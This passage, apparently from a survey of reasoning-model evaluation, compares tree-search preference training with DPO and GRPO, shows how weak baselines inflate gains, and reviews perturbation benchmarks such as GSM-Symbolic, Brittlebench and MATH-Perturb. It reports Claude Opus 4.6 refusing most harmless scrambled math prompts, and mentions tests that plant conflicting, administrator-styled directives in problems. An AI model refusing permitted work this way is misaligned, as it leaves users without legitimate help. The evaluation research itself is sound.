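Xie and colleagues compared their trained model with a vote over samples from plain decoding. On MATH, the vote passed 35% and was still improving as they added samples, while the trained model's accuracy stayed at about 32.2%. The version with reference solutions reached only 34.7%. With many samples per question, voting without any of this training therefore gave the best MATH score.

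Voting did worse on the science questions. On SciQ it leveled off at about 84%, while the trained model reached 88.6% with a single answer. One would expect this if the starting model's most common answer was often wrong, since more samples can't fix that. Xie and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already prepared the model well for MATH, so preference training had less to add.

Their graphs of this comparison also show a cumulative pass rate, which counts a problem as solved once any version of the model so far has solved it. This rate cannot fall during training, even if the latest version is getting worse. For someone who will use a single version of the model, the relevant number is that version's accuracy.

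### What a rising score can hide

The accuracy of a single version rose and fell in cycles, so the measured gain depends on when training stops. If a tester chooses the stopping point using the same problems that produce the final score, the trained model has many chances at a lucky result while the baseline has only one. Choosing the stopping point on a separate set of problems avoids this.

Xie and colleagues also warn about longer chains of thought, as in the rain forest example. On MATH, they present longer reasoning as an improvement, but two examples they offer as successes show that the steps still need checking. In one, f(x) = x⁷ + ax³ + cx and f(5) = 3, and the question asks for f(−5). Every power is odd, so the answer is −3. The trained model gives that answer, but its working writes the middle term of f(5) as 5a instead of 125a. In the other, f(c) is 3/(2c − 3), but the model asserts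 that f(c) = c for every c.

### Tree search against cheaper ways to vary solutions

A search might help simply by producing a wider variety of solutions, in which case cheaper methods could do the same job. Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They produced five solutions per problem in four ways:

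- plain sampling at a high temperature
- a prompt that asks the model to think, reflect and then answer
- MCTS
- Diversified-ThinkSolve (DTS), which asks the model for five approaches in a sentence or two each, then has it write a solution for each approach

They kept problems on which two or three of the five solutions were correct. For each problem, they paired the correct solution that a reward model scored highest with the highest-scoring wrong one, which gave each method about 1,100 to 1,600 pairs. The table gives each method's best accuracy in percent, without examples in the prompt, and the compute it used to generate solutions relative to plain sampling.

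| Source of the pairs | Relative cost | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 76.1 | 48.2 |
| Plain sampling | 1.00 | 80.7 | 52.2 |
| Think-and-reflect prompt | 1.99 | 77.6 | 51.2 |
| MCTS | 4.85 | 79.0 | 50.8 |
| DTS | 1.03 | 83.2 | 52.4 |

MCTS scored below plain sampling on both benchmarks. But the search used only two simulations and a depth of one, and all the pairs compared whole solutions. The result is evidence against using a small search to generate varied solutions, and is little evidence either way about step-level pairs from a deeper search.

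The token counts may also make the search look less efficient than it is. The 482 tokens for plain sampling appear to cover the prompt and one solution, while the 2,336 for MCTS cover every call in a search that supplied five. If so, sampling five solutions would use about 2,400 tokens, roughly the same as the search.

Each score in the table is the best of many. For each source of pairs, Dokmeci and colleagues tried 19 combinations of training method and settings, and tested the model after each of five passes through the data. This produced 95 trained versions per source, compared with one untrained model. Picking the best version probably exaggerates every gain over the untrained model, but it should affect the ranking of the four sources less.

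It also hides failures. Training with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, gave 50.6% on MATH-500 after one pass through the MCTS pairs and 9.8% after three. DPO on the same pairs fell from 49.2% after two passes to 37.8% after five. Dokmeci and colleagues suspect that the MCTS pairs contained conflicting signals. Training on DTS pairs never collapsed in this way.

### Step-level pairs against reinforcement learning

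The solutions in these experiments were short. Xie and colleagues limited their model to 512 tokens, while a current reasoning model may write thousands, and in a longer solution it is harder to tell from the final answer which step went wrong. In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) compared three kinds of training on long solutions. They first fine-tuned three open models on about 80,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, then trained each one further with solution-level DPO, step-level DPO or GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method.

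The three methods used the same pool of problems, with four sampled solutions per problem. The table shows average accuracy in percent on two mathematics benchmarks, one science benchmark and one logic benchmark.

| Base model | Solution-level DPO | Step-level DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0 | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.4 | 60.3 | 59.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 59.1 | 60.0 |

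Step-level pairs beat solution-level pairs by 5.8 to 7.5 points, a much larger and steadier advantage than Xie and colleagues found in mathematics. Longer solutions may explain this, though the models and training data also differed.

Step-level training kept its advantage over solution-level training under majority voting. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, a vote over 32 samples raised the Qwen 7B model's score to 53.0% after solution-level training and to 70.5% after step-level training. A single attempt after step-level training scored 48.5%, which is lower than the score for solution-level training with a vote.

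Xiong and colleagues built these step-level pairs without a full tree search. They took a partial solution, sampled alternative next steps, and estimated each step's chance of success from eight continuations. They kept a pair only if the logarithms of the two estimates differed by more than 0.4. For example, a pair with six successes against four just qualifies, because log(6/4) is about 0.405, but a pair with five against four does not. The results therefore support comparing steps, but they don't show that doing so requires a search tree.

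GRPO did about as well as step-level DPO without comparing steps. The gaps between them were less than one point, and neither method was consistently ahead. GRPO may have been at a disadvantage, since its training solutions were limited to 4,096 tokens, while DPO's could be twice as long. The budgets matched in the number of problems and samples but not in total computation, because scoring a step requires generating extra continuations.

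*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* also describes tree-based training in late 2026 as often only modestly better than GRPO or about level with it. The paper adds a small layer that uses the model's internal state to estimate how familiar a line of reasoning is, so that visit counts aren't split between different wordings of the same idea.

Using the new counts in both training and answering raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.96 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.37 for Qwen3-4B, compared with standard MCTS. Most of this gain came from better search at answer time, since changing only the counts used for answering, with the trained model held fixed, accounts for 3.79 and 2.71 points. The remaining gain, about 1.2 and 1.7 points, came from better search during training.

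### How a weak baseline inflates a gain

All of these comparisons depend on measuring the baseline properly. Suppose an untrained model solves 70 of 100 problems but puts only 50 of its correct answers where the scoring program looks for them, so it scores 50%. Almost any training that rewards answers the program can find could raise the score to 70% without the model solving any more problems.

Changing the prompt alone can have an effect of this size. In the experiments by Dokmeci and colleagues, the untrained model scored 76.1% on GSM8K without examples and 83.9% with five worked examples in the prompt, which is higher than the 83.2% their best trained model scored without examples. When the trained and untrained models were both given the examples, the largest gain from training fell from 7.1 points to 2.1, and plain sampling with DPO had the highest score, 86.0%.

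In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for this problem. They compared each paper's starting scores with the model developer's figures or with standardized tests. Most papers substantially underreported the starting model's accuracy, and in several the trained model scored below the starting model's properly measured accuracy. Likely causes included unsuitable answer formats, faulty answer extraction, temperatures other than the recommended one and token limits that were too low.

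One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards. It reported an accuracy of about 49% before training, but a standardized test gave 64.3%. If the trained model's score is right, random rewards raised accuracy by only about six points from that higher starting figure. But Chandak and colleagues did not use the standardized test on the trained models, which might also have scored higher on it. Their check therefore leaves the size of these gains uncertain, but it does not show that the gains are zero.

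Software errors can also weaken a baseline. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced one to DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training often splits a batch of examples into parts and adds up what the model should learn from each. In one configuration, DeepSpeed passed on only the first part and silently dropped the rest. A second bug, in other training software, gave each part equal weight regardless of how much text it contained.

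Fixing both bugs raised the average score of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six benchmarks from 48.3 to 54.0. The bugs had made several newer methods, which blend fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, look better than they were. The DeepSpeed bug had lowered the scores of the fine-tuned baselines but not those of the new methods, which ran on different software.

With correct software, fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on mathematics benchmarks, while the best of the newer methods had a reported average of 53.2. On Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding averages were 43.7 and 21.5. The DeepSpeed bug dates from September 2024, so it can't have affected the baselines of Xie and colleagues.

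A baseline can be weak even when the code has no bug. Limozin and colleagues reproduced one paper's fine-tuning baseline with that paper's settings, including a learning rate ten times lower than in related work, and got an average score of 48.3. With more usual settings, the same model reached 53.8, which reduced the new method's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1.

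## Testing with rewritten problems that keep the same answer

A gain over a fair baseline may still depend on the exact problems in the benchmark. To check this, a tester can rewrite the problems in ways that should not make them harder, then test both the trained model and the baseline on the originals and the rewrites. If training raised accuracy from 70% to 80% on the originals but only from 68% to 71% on the rewrites, most of the gain did not carry over to the rewrites.

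### Building the rewrites

The simplest rewrites leave the correct answer unchanged. In the bakery problem, a tester can change the rolls to buns, reword "sells 30 rolls" as "customers buy 30 of the rolls", misspell "trays", or add that 4 of the trays are blue, and the answer is still 26. Reordering the facts also preserves the answer, as long as no sentence relies on an earlier one.

Changing the numbers in a problem changes the answer but not the method. The tester turns the problem into a template, with a variable for each name and number, and writes a formula for the answer. If a bakery fills t trays with r rolls each and sells s rolls, t × r − s rolls are left. The template also needs conditions, such as s not exceeding t × r. Setting t = 9, r = 6 and s = 25 gives a new problem whose answer is 29, so a model can't get it right by repeating the original answer, 26.

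A faulty rewrite makes a sound model look fragile, so someone should solve each rewrite by hand without seeing the expected answer. When templates produce thousands of questions, the tester can check every template and a sample of its questions. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) read ten random questions from each template and reviewed any question that fewer than two of their 25 models had solved.

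In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the wording and layout of eight benchmarks. They counted a change as harmless if it left the correct answer unchanged and removed nothing needed to reach it. A language model judged 100 examples of each kind of change on each benchmark, and three experts judged smaller samples of the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted words. The rewrite kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases. Automatic rewriting can go wrong much more often. Golsefid had a language model write 5,673 candidate tests and rejected 1,200 of them, about one in five, because they failed automatic checks.

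The rewrites also need to match the originals in difficulty. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) measures the load of digits in a question, when numbers are redrawn, by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. The bakery problem, with 7, 8 and 30, has a load of about 3.2. With 70 trays, 80 rolls and 300 sales, the load is about 6.2, although the method is the same. A tester can keep only the draws whose load is close to the original's. The measure leaves out fractions and doesn't capture how hard the operations are, so it is only a first check.

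### Scoring the drop

Let A₀ be a model's accuracy on the original problems, and let A₁ to Aₖ be its accuracy on each of k kinds of rewrite. Three scores describe the result:

- average drop = A₀ − (A₁ + … + Aₖ) / k
- worst drop = A₀ − the lowest of A₁ to Aₖ
- share of families solved in full = families with every version correct / all families

If a model misses one of ten original problems, then misses one, two and three of the ten in three kinds of rewrite, its average drop is 10 points and its worst drop is 20. It solves 70% of the families in full if the misses all fall on the same three problems, but only 30% if every miss falls on a different problem. The drops are the same in both cases, so only the third score, the share of families solved in full, shows how widely the errors are spread.

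As a tester adds more kinds of rewrite, the worst drop tends to grow, because each kind is another chance of a low score. The share of families solved in full can stay the same or fall, but it cannot rise. Both scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same rewrites. They also combine the effect of rewriting with ordinary variation between runs, and a tester can separate the two by running every version several times.

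Romanou and colleagues add a score for how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording. They mark each answer 1 or 0 and split the variance of the marks into differences between problems and differences between versions of the same problem. Suppose there are two problems with four versions each, and the model solves all four versions of the first and two of the second. The total variance is 0.1875, with 0.0625 from differences between the problems and 0.125 from differences between versions, so two-thirds of the variance comes from the wording. This share does not measure how many errors a model makes, so a model that makes very few can still have a high share if those few depend on the wording.

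### The 2024 case against reasoning

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 test problems from GSM8K, the grade-school math benchmark, into templates and generated 50 new versions of each problem. They divided the 5,000 questions into 50 sets, each with one version of every problem, and tested 25 models from 2024 or earlier on them. They included eight worked examples in each prompt and set the temperature to 0 for models that supported it.

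Accuracy on the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, two small open models. For 21 of the 25 models, accuracy on the original problems was above the center of the range for the new versions. The table shows some of the results in percent. The last column is for GSM-NoOp, a separate set in which each question also contains a statement that should not affect the answer.

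| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 10.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names lowered accuracy slightly, changing the numbers lowered it more, and adding irrelevant statements lowered it by far the most, by up to about 65 percentage points. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

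Worked examples didn't reliably keep models from being misled by an irrelevant statement in a question. In one experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues included eight other versions of the same question in the prompt, with full solutions and without the irrelevant statement. The strongest models tested this way improved little, although some weaker ones improved a lot. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

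### The dispute over new numbers

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an early statistical critique from ICLR Blogposts, argues that much of the variation in scores between sets is expected by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question independently, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. Most scores would then fall between 72% and 88%, a range at least as wide as those Mirzadeh and colleagues reported.

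The critique also tested whether each model's overall drop was larger than chance would explain. Three of the 25 models were significantly worse on the new versions, one was significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant change. Combined tests on two groups of seven models, chosen to be as independent as possible, found weak evidence of a general decline.

Two of those four significant changes may come from an error in the original results table. It lists the same score on the new questions, 25.6%, for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7b, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. It also lists 74.6% for both versions of Llama3-8b. When Długosz and colleagues reran the base models, Gemma-7b's score barely changed, from 48.0% to 47.7%, while Llama3-8b's fell from 55.0% to 47.4% instead of improving.

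Another objection is that the rewritten problems can use larger numbers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template comes from a problem about 62 toys, but it draws the total from between 100 and 500. The critique in ICLR Blogposts estimated how often two models would get all three sums in this problem right with the larger numbers and with numbers closer to the original. For Phi-3.5-mini, the larger numbers lowered the chance from 86.6% to 82.1%. This 4.5-point drop is about three-quarters as large as the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole test, but it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

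Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked for arithmetic errors and thought them too rare to matter. In solutions by Gemma2-9b-it, 98.9% of the equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. But if a solution has four equations and errors are independent, the chance that all four are correct falls from about 95.7% to 93.4%. That would explain a little over two points of the model's 7.9-point drop.

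They also replied that the statistical model is unsuitable because someone who understands a problem does not solve it with a fixed probability. They argued that a language model that solves the original problem should also solve every version with new names, and Gemma2-9b did not. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. Their standard is a reasonable definition of ideal robustness, but falling short of it doesn't show that a model only imitates its training data, because someone who understands a problem can still copy a number wrongly.

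The 2026 reanalysis by Długosz and colleagues is the most careful look at the new numbers. They ran 20 of the original open models again and fitted this model to each one's answers:

log-odds of a correct answer = ease of the template + b × v

Here v is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version. The first term accounts for some templates being easier than others, so b measures the effect of replacing a problem with a new version of it. The odds ratio is e to the power b. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, it was 0.23, so the odds of a correct answer were about a quarter as high on the new versions as on the originals.

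Eight of the 20 models scored statistically significantly lower on the new versions, by 6.9 to 20.3 points, and none scored significantly higher. After a correction for testing 20 models at once, only phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant. But 19 of the 20 models scored lower, and the average drop was about 5.3 points. With 100 original problems, a nonsignificant result for one model is weak evidence that its drop was zero.

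Długosz and colleagues then added the load of digits to the equation, since the new versions contained larger numbers. The effect of the new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight models, but this doesn't mean that larger numbers fully explain those four drops. The odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59 for Phi-3.5-mini, but only from 0.42 to 0.49 for gemma-2b.

The eight models also wrote short programs, so that a computer did the arithmetic. With the simpler of two program formats, phi-2 scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions, so its large drop disappeared. With the other format, none of the eight had a significant drop. These results are consistent with arithmetic causing many of the errors, although the change of format may have helped in other ways.

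### The dispute over irrelevant statements

The drops in accuracy from adding irrelevant statements are far too large to be chance, and the critique in ICLR Blogposts found them significant for all 25 models. Their interpretation depends on whether the statements really were irrelevant. One question asks, in effect, how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins if we plan to donate 3 loaves and 2 muffins from the purchase. The expected answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably think it is meant to affect the calculation.

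Another published example is clearer. Liam buys supplies at prices described as current, prices were 10% lower last year, and the model must work out what he should pay now. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. So at least some of the errors on the original set were real errors of reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release the set, so outsiders can't count how many of its questions were ambiguous.

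A rerun in March 2026 tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It needed new questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a statement meant to be irrelevant for each of 945 problems. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged the added statement to be truly irrelevant in only 117 of the questions. On those, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

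This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the measured effect in the new set, but the filter may also have removed fair questions. One rejected statement gave the weight of the same bags last season, which most readers would probably ignore. If a model removes whatever might mislead models, the remaining questions will be easy for them. This is less of a concern because a second filter, by Claude Opus, kept 36% of the questions instead of 12% and still left no significant drop. But the stricter set has only 117 questions, so a drop of a few points could go undetected.

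Despite the dispute, the results still show that many small models from 2024 did somewhat worse when the numbers changed, partly because the new numbers were larger. They also show that some models of that time used irrelevant information in their calculations when the question gave them no reason to. The results don't support a general claim that language models can't reason, least of all current ones. Golsefid found that even some older models could ignore irrelevant sentences that had passed a relevance check. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's gemini-2.5-flash kept nearly all of their accuracy, but gpt-4o-mini lost much of its accuracy.

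### How selection can create a drop

Testing only the problems that a model has already solved, in order to separate robustness from ability, can produce an apparent drop in accuracy where none exists. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, whatever the wording. A tester gives it four attempts at each problem and keeps only those it solves every time. Since 0.9⁴ is about 0.66, about 66 problems remain, and the model's recorded accuracy on them is 100%. The tester then rewrites these problems harmlessly, and the model solves 90% of the rewrites, so its accuracy appears to fall by 10 percentage points.

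The apparent drop in accuracy from 100% to 90% comes from how the tester selected the problems, not from the rewrites. The tester kept the problems on which the model had been lucky, and the model was less lucky on the next attempt. Four fresh attempts at the original problems would also average 90%.

The size of the error depends on how the model's successes are spread across the problems. If it always solves 50 of them and solves the other 50 half the time, the filter keeps all of the first group and about three of the second. The model's accuracy on new attempts at the kept problems is then about 97%, so the false drop is only three points. A tester can't know the right correction in advance, but can avoid the error by choosing the problems with one set of attempts, then running the originals again alongside the rewrites and comparing only the new results.

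In their reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues judge the new versions by whether the model had solved the original once, which creates a related difficulty. The model may have solved the original because its wording happened to suit the model. Repeating the original doesn't help much, since at temperature 0 the result will usually be the same. The tester can instead reverse the selection by keeping the problems that the model solved in one rewritten version and then measuring its accuracy on the originals. If accuracy falls as much in that direction, the model is sensitive to wording but has no special advantage on the originals.

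### Scrambled competition problems

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tested newer models on harder problems. They applied 13 changes to the text of problems from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students. None of the changes affects the answer. They fall into four groups:

- substitutions, such as inserting "not not" before a word or replacing words with opposites and defining the replacements
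- mixing the text with that of a second problem, line by line, word by word or letter by letter
- reversing the order of the sentences, of the words, or of the letters in each word
- writing the text in a grid, for instance in a zigzag or around the edge of a rectangle

The researchers described the change in the prompt and told the model to recover the original text before solving the problem. They left out these instructions for double negatives, which need no explanation. They gave three commercial models eight attempts at each problem and gave five open models sixteen.

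Accuracy fell on average by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the open models, it fell on average by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. All the models handled the substitutions fairly well. The open models did worst when the change broke words into letters, and their accuracy fell to zero on some of these tasks.

Much of this comes from how models read text as tokens. A familiar word such as "least" may be a single token, but its reversal, "tsael", breaks into fragments that the model has rarely seen together. A model that can't reconstruct the words can't start on the mathematics. The direction of the text also matters. Gemini solved 99% of the AIME 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The problems were the same, so the difference must come from the decoding. A tester can measure decoding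 directly by asking the model to write out the original text and checking it, then score the mathematics only where the text is right.

Claude Opus 4.6 had an average drop of 52%, almost as large as the worst open model's, but this was because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. Refusals are a problem for users with legitimate questions, but they are not evidence of bad reasoning.

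Refusals and wrong answers need separate scores. If a model refuses 50 of 100 rewritten problems and solves 45 of the other 50, its accuracy is 45% overall and 90% on the problems it attempted. The second figure can overstate the ability of a model that refuses the harder problems, so a fair comparison uses the model's accuracy on the original versions of the 50 problems it attempted.

Token limits can also hide the cause of a failure. Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens. On text written around a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote about 27,000 tokens on average and solved no problems, so many of its attempts may have reached the limit. Format can also hide the cause. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples in their prompt, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the original GSM8K problems fell from 55% to 21%, and many of its answers were empty.

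A second experiment by Golikov and colleagues avoids the decoding problem. They put several ordinary, unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open model they tested, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem as more problems came before it. Attention is the weight a model puts on earlier text as it writes. In the models they examined, the middle and later layers put 10% to 16.5% of their attention on problems the model had already finished. The researchers think this leftover text interferes with the new solution. The attention figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. The experiment is a useful kind of rewrite for testers because each problem stays the same and only the text around it changes.

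### Typos, padding and paraphrase

*Brittlebench* tests changes that are more common in users' writing than zigzag text, such as typing errors. It uses six multiple-choice benchmarks, one grade-school mathematics benchmark and one programming benchmark. The table gives the worst drop within each group of changes, in percentage points, averaged over the multiple-choice benchmarks. Padding means extra spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt, and added context includes emotional phrases and descriptions of a role for the model to play.

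| Model | Typos and other word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-32b | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama3.3-70b | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Every model, including the largest, performed worse when words were changed. Padding made some open models perform much worse but barely affected the commercial ones. Paraphrasing had little effect on most models, but GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and a model's paraphrase may be easier to read than the original. Paraphrases written by people could be a harder test.

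Romanou and colleagues found that combining changes usually made performance worse. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, some pairs of changes lowered accuracy by up to about 45%. The order of the two changes also affected the result.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, so one score is a poor basis for choosing between similar models. That figure counts even a swap between two neighbors, so it doesn't mean that the rankings were mostly meaningless. Some swaps may also be unrelated to the wording, because each result comes from a single run.

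*Brittlebench* provides better evidence about how models read questions than about how they reason. On the multiple-choice questions, the prompt asked for the letter of the answer, and GPT-5 ran with minimal thinking, so its results are probably a lower limit on what it can do. In a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5 on three kinds of word change, Romanou and colleagues found that a chain of thought raised overall accuracy but only reduced the drop caused by the changes from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

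### Raising the severity step by step

A single drop in accuracy doesn't show how much change a model can tolerate. In August 2026, Golsefid built a test that makes changes of increasing severity, in five levels, to the 100 original problems behind *GSM-Symbolic*. Six kinds of change keep the answer the same: paraphrase, misspelling, formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding with unneeded detail, and conflicting instructions. A seventh makes the question unanswerable, so it belongs with the tests in the next section.

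Most of the levels depend on how much of the text has changed, not on how much the tester asked a language model to change. Severity is 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two versions. If a tester adds 100 characters to a 100-character problem, M is 100 and T is 300, so the severity is about 0.33.

Golsefid reports two scores besides accuracy. Stability is accuracy with each test weighted by its severity. A model that solves a test with severity 0.1 and fails one with severity 0.4 has an accuracy of 50% but a stability of 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%. The collapse point is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the original problems. For a model that scores 90% on the original problems, the threshold is 72%.

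Neither o4-mini nor gemini-2.5-flash collapsed at any level of paraphrase, misspelling, formatting, irrelevant sentences or padding. But gpt-4o-mini collapsed at the first level of irrelevant sentences and the third level of padding, and phi4-mini collapsed at the second level of misspelling.

Accuracy looks much worse when averaged over all seven kinds of change, falling from 98% on the originals to 65% at level five for o4-mini, and from 94% to 46% for gemini-2.5-flash. Most of that fall comes from unanswerable questions with an impossible premise, which make up part of level five. The overall curve therefore badly understates how well both models handle harmless rewording.

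All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions, though the two strongest did so only at the highest level. These tests leave the problem unchanged but add a directive, which is a mild suggestion at the lower levels and may be a command in the name of an administrator at the highest. Golsefid always counts the original answer as correct. That is right if the added text comes from someone without authority over the task, but if it comes from the user, the user may want the model to follow it. A tester should decide which case applies before counting a model's compliance as a failure.

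### Does training on rewrites help in general?

If rewrites expose a weakness, developers can train the model on them, and its score on that kind of rewrite will probably rise. The model may have become better at reasoning, or it may only have learned to expect that kind of change.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried a small version of this experiment with problems that had extra conditions. In one original problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A harder version lowers the price again after 25 minutes, so the hour costs $24. A still harder one also takes 25% off any bill over $10, which reduces the cost to $18. Unlike harmless rewrites, these changes affect the answer and add work, but they show whether training on one kind of change carries over to the next.

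The researchers fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra condition, built from different templates than the test problems. The model improved slightly on new problems with one extra condition and got worse on problems with two. They took this as a sign that more training data won't improve reasoning. One small model, one kind of change and one training method are too little evidence for that claim, but the experiment does show that training can improve a model on one kind of problem without improving it on a related kind.

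Training can greatly reduce sensitivity to wording, as it did for Qwen3-4B in *Beyond Compression*, but that result covers only paraphrases, not misspellings or irrelevant sentences. The results from 2026 give some reason to doubt that robustness to one kind of change carries over to others. The weaker models Golsefid tested stayed accurate under some kinds of change but lost much of their accuracy under others, and the open models that Golikov and colleagues tested could handle substituted words but not scrambled letters. This evidence is indirect, since it comes from comparing finished models, not versions of one model with and without training on rewrites.

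A direct test would train one copy of a model on a single kind of rewrite, such as paraphrases, and another copy on the same number of new problems in the usual style. It would then compare the copies on paraphrases and on rewrites neither had practiced, such as those with irrelevant sentences or redrawn numbers. If the first copy did better only on paraphrases, it would have learned just to handle paraphrases. Smaller drops in accuracy on the other rewrites as well would mean the training had improved something more general. The same design works for search-based preference training if the comparison copy is trained on pairs from plain sampling.

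## Testing whether the model notices a changed or unsolvable problem

A model that repeats a memorized answer looks stable under rewrites that keep that answer correct. To detect the memorization, a tester also needs rewrites that make the original answer incorrect.

### Building rewrites that matter

The table shows three such rewrites of the bakery problem, in which a bakery fills 7 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30.

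| Type of edit | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Change the method | "sells 30 rolls" becomes "sells all but 30 rolls" | 30 |
| Remove a premise | Delete "with 8 rolls each" | The tray size is missing |
| Add a contradiction | Add "The trays hold 40 rolls in total" | 7 trays of 8 hold 56 rolls, not 40 |

The edit should be small, so that the problem still resembles the original. If the edited problem has a solution, its answer must differ from the original's, or a model that repeats the original answer will be marked correct. Someone should check that problems meant to be unsolvable have no solution, since another sentence may supply a deleted fact or another interpretation may remove a contradiction.

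*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) made problems from GSM8K and two other benchmarks unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. This method is quick, but "How many rolls are left?" with no context is much easier to recognize as unanswerable than a problem with one missing number.

The test should mix solvable and unsolvable problems, because otherwise a model that declines every problem gets a perfect score. The wording of the prompt also matters, since an instruction to give a number may lead the model to guess, and a warning that some problems have no solution gives it a hint. Running the test with both prompts shows how much the hint helps.

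### Scoring each outcome separately

Suppose two models each report the contradiction in 20 of 100 contradictory problems. One gives the original answer to the other 80. The other runs out of tokens on 70 and gives new wrong answers to 10. Both score 20%, but the first is probably not checking the premises, while the second may have got stuck on the contradiction and might do better with a larger budget. A tester can keep such cases apart by counting six outcomes:

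- a correct answer to a solvable problem
- a refusal that gives the right reason
- a refusal of a solvable problem, or one that gives a wrong reason
- a repeat of the original answer
- any other wrong answer
- no answer within the token budget

A model that declines a contradictory problem as "too difficult" has not found the contradiction, so *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) scores the reason for a refusal separately from the refusal itself. Repeating the original answer doesn't prove memorization, because a model that has never seen the bakery problem would still answer 26 if it misread "all but 30" as "30".

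Recall and precision summarize the model's refusals. Recall is the share of unsolvable problems that the model declines, and precision is the share of declined problems that are unsolvable. If a model declines 40 of 50 unsolvable problems and 10 of 50 solvable ones, both are 80%.

### Problems that need a new method

For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctoral students rewrite 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The students wrote two versions of each problem, each with a small edit that changed the answer. The original method still worked on one version but failed on the other, for instance because the edit raised the degree of a polynomial or removed a symmetry that had simplified the problem. A second person checked each answer, and the researchers rechecked every problem on which the answer from OpenAI's o1-mini differed from the key.

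The models could not run code, because a program that tries every possibility can solve many of these problems however they are edited. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the 18 models, and how many of their wrong answers on the new-method problems matched the answer to the original problem.

| Model | Original | Same method | New method | Errors repeating the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
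| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 10 of 61 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 14 of 169 |
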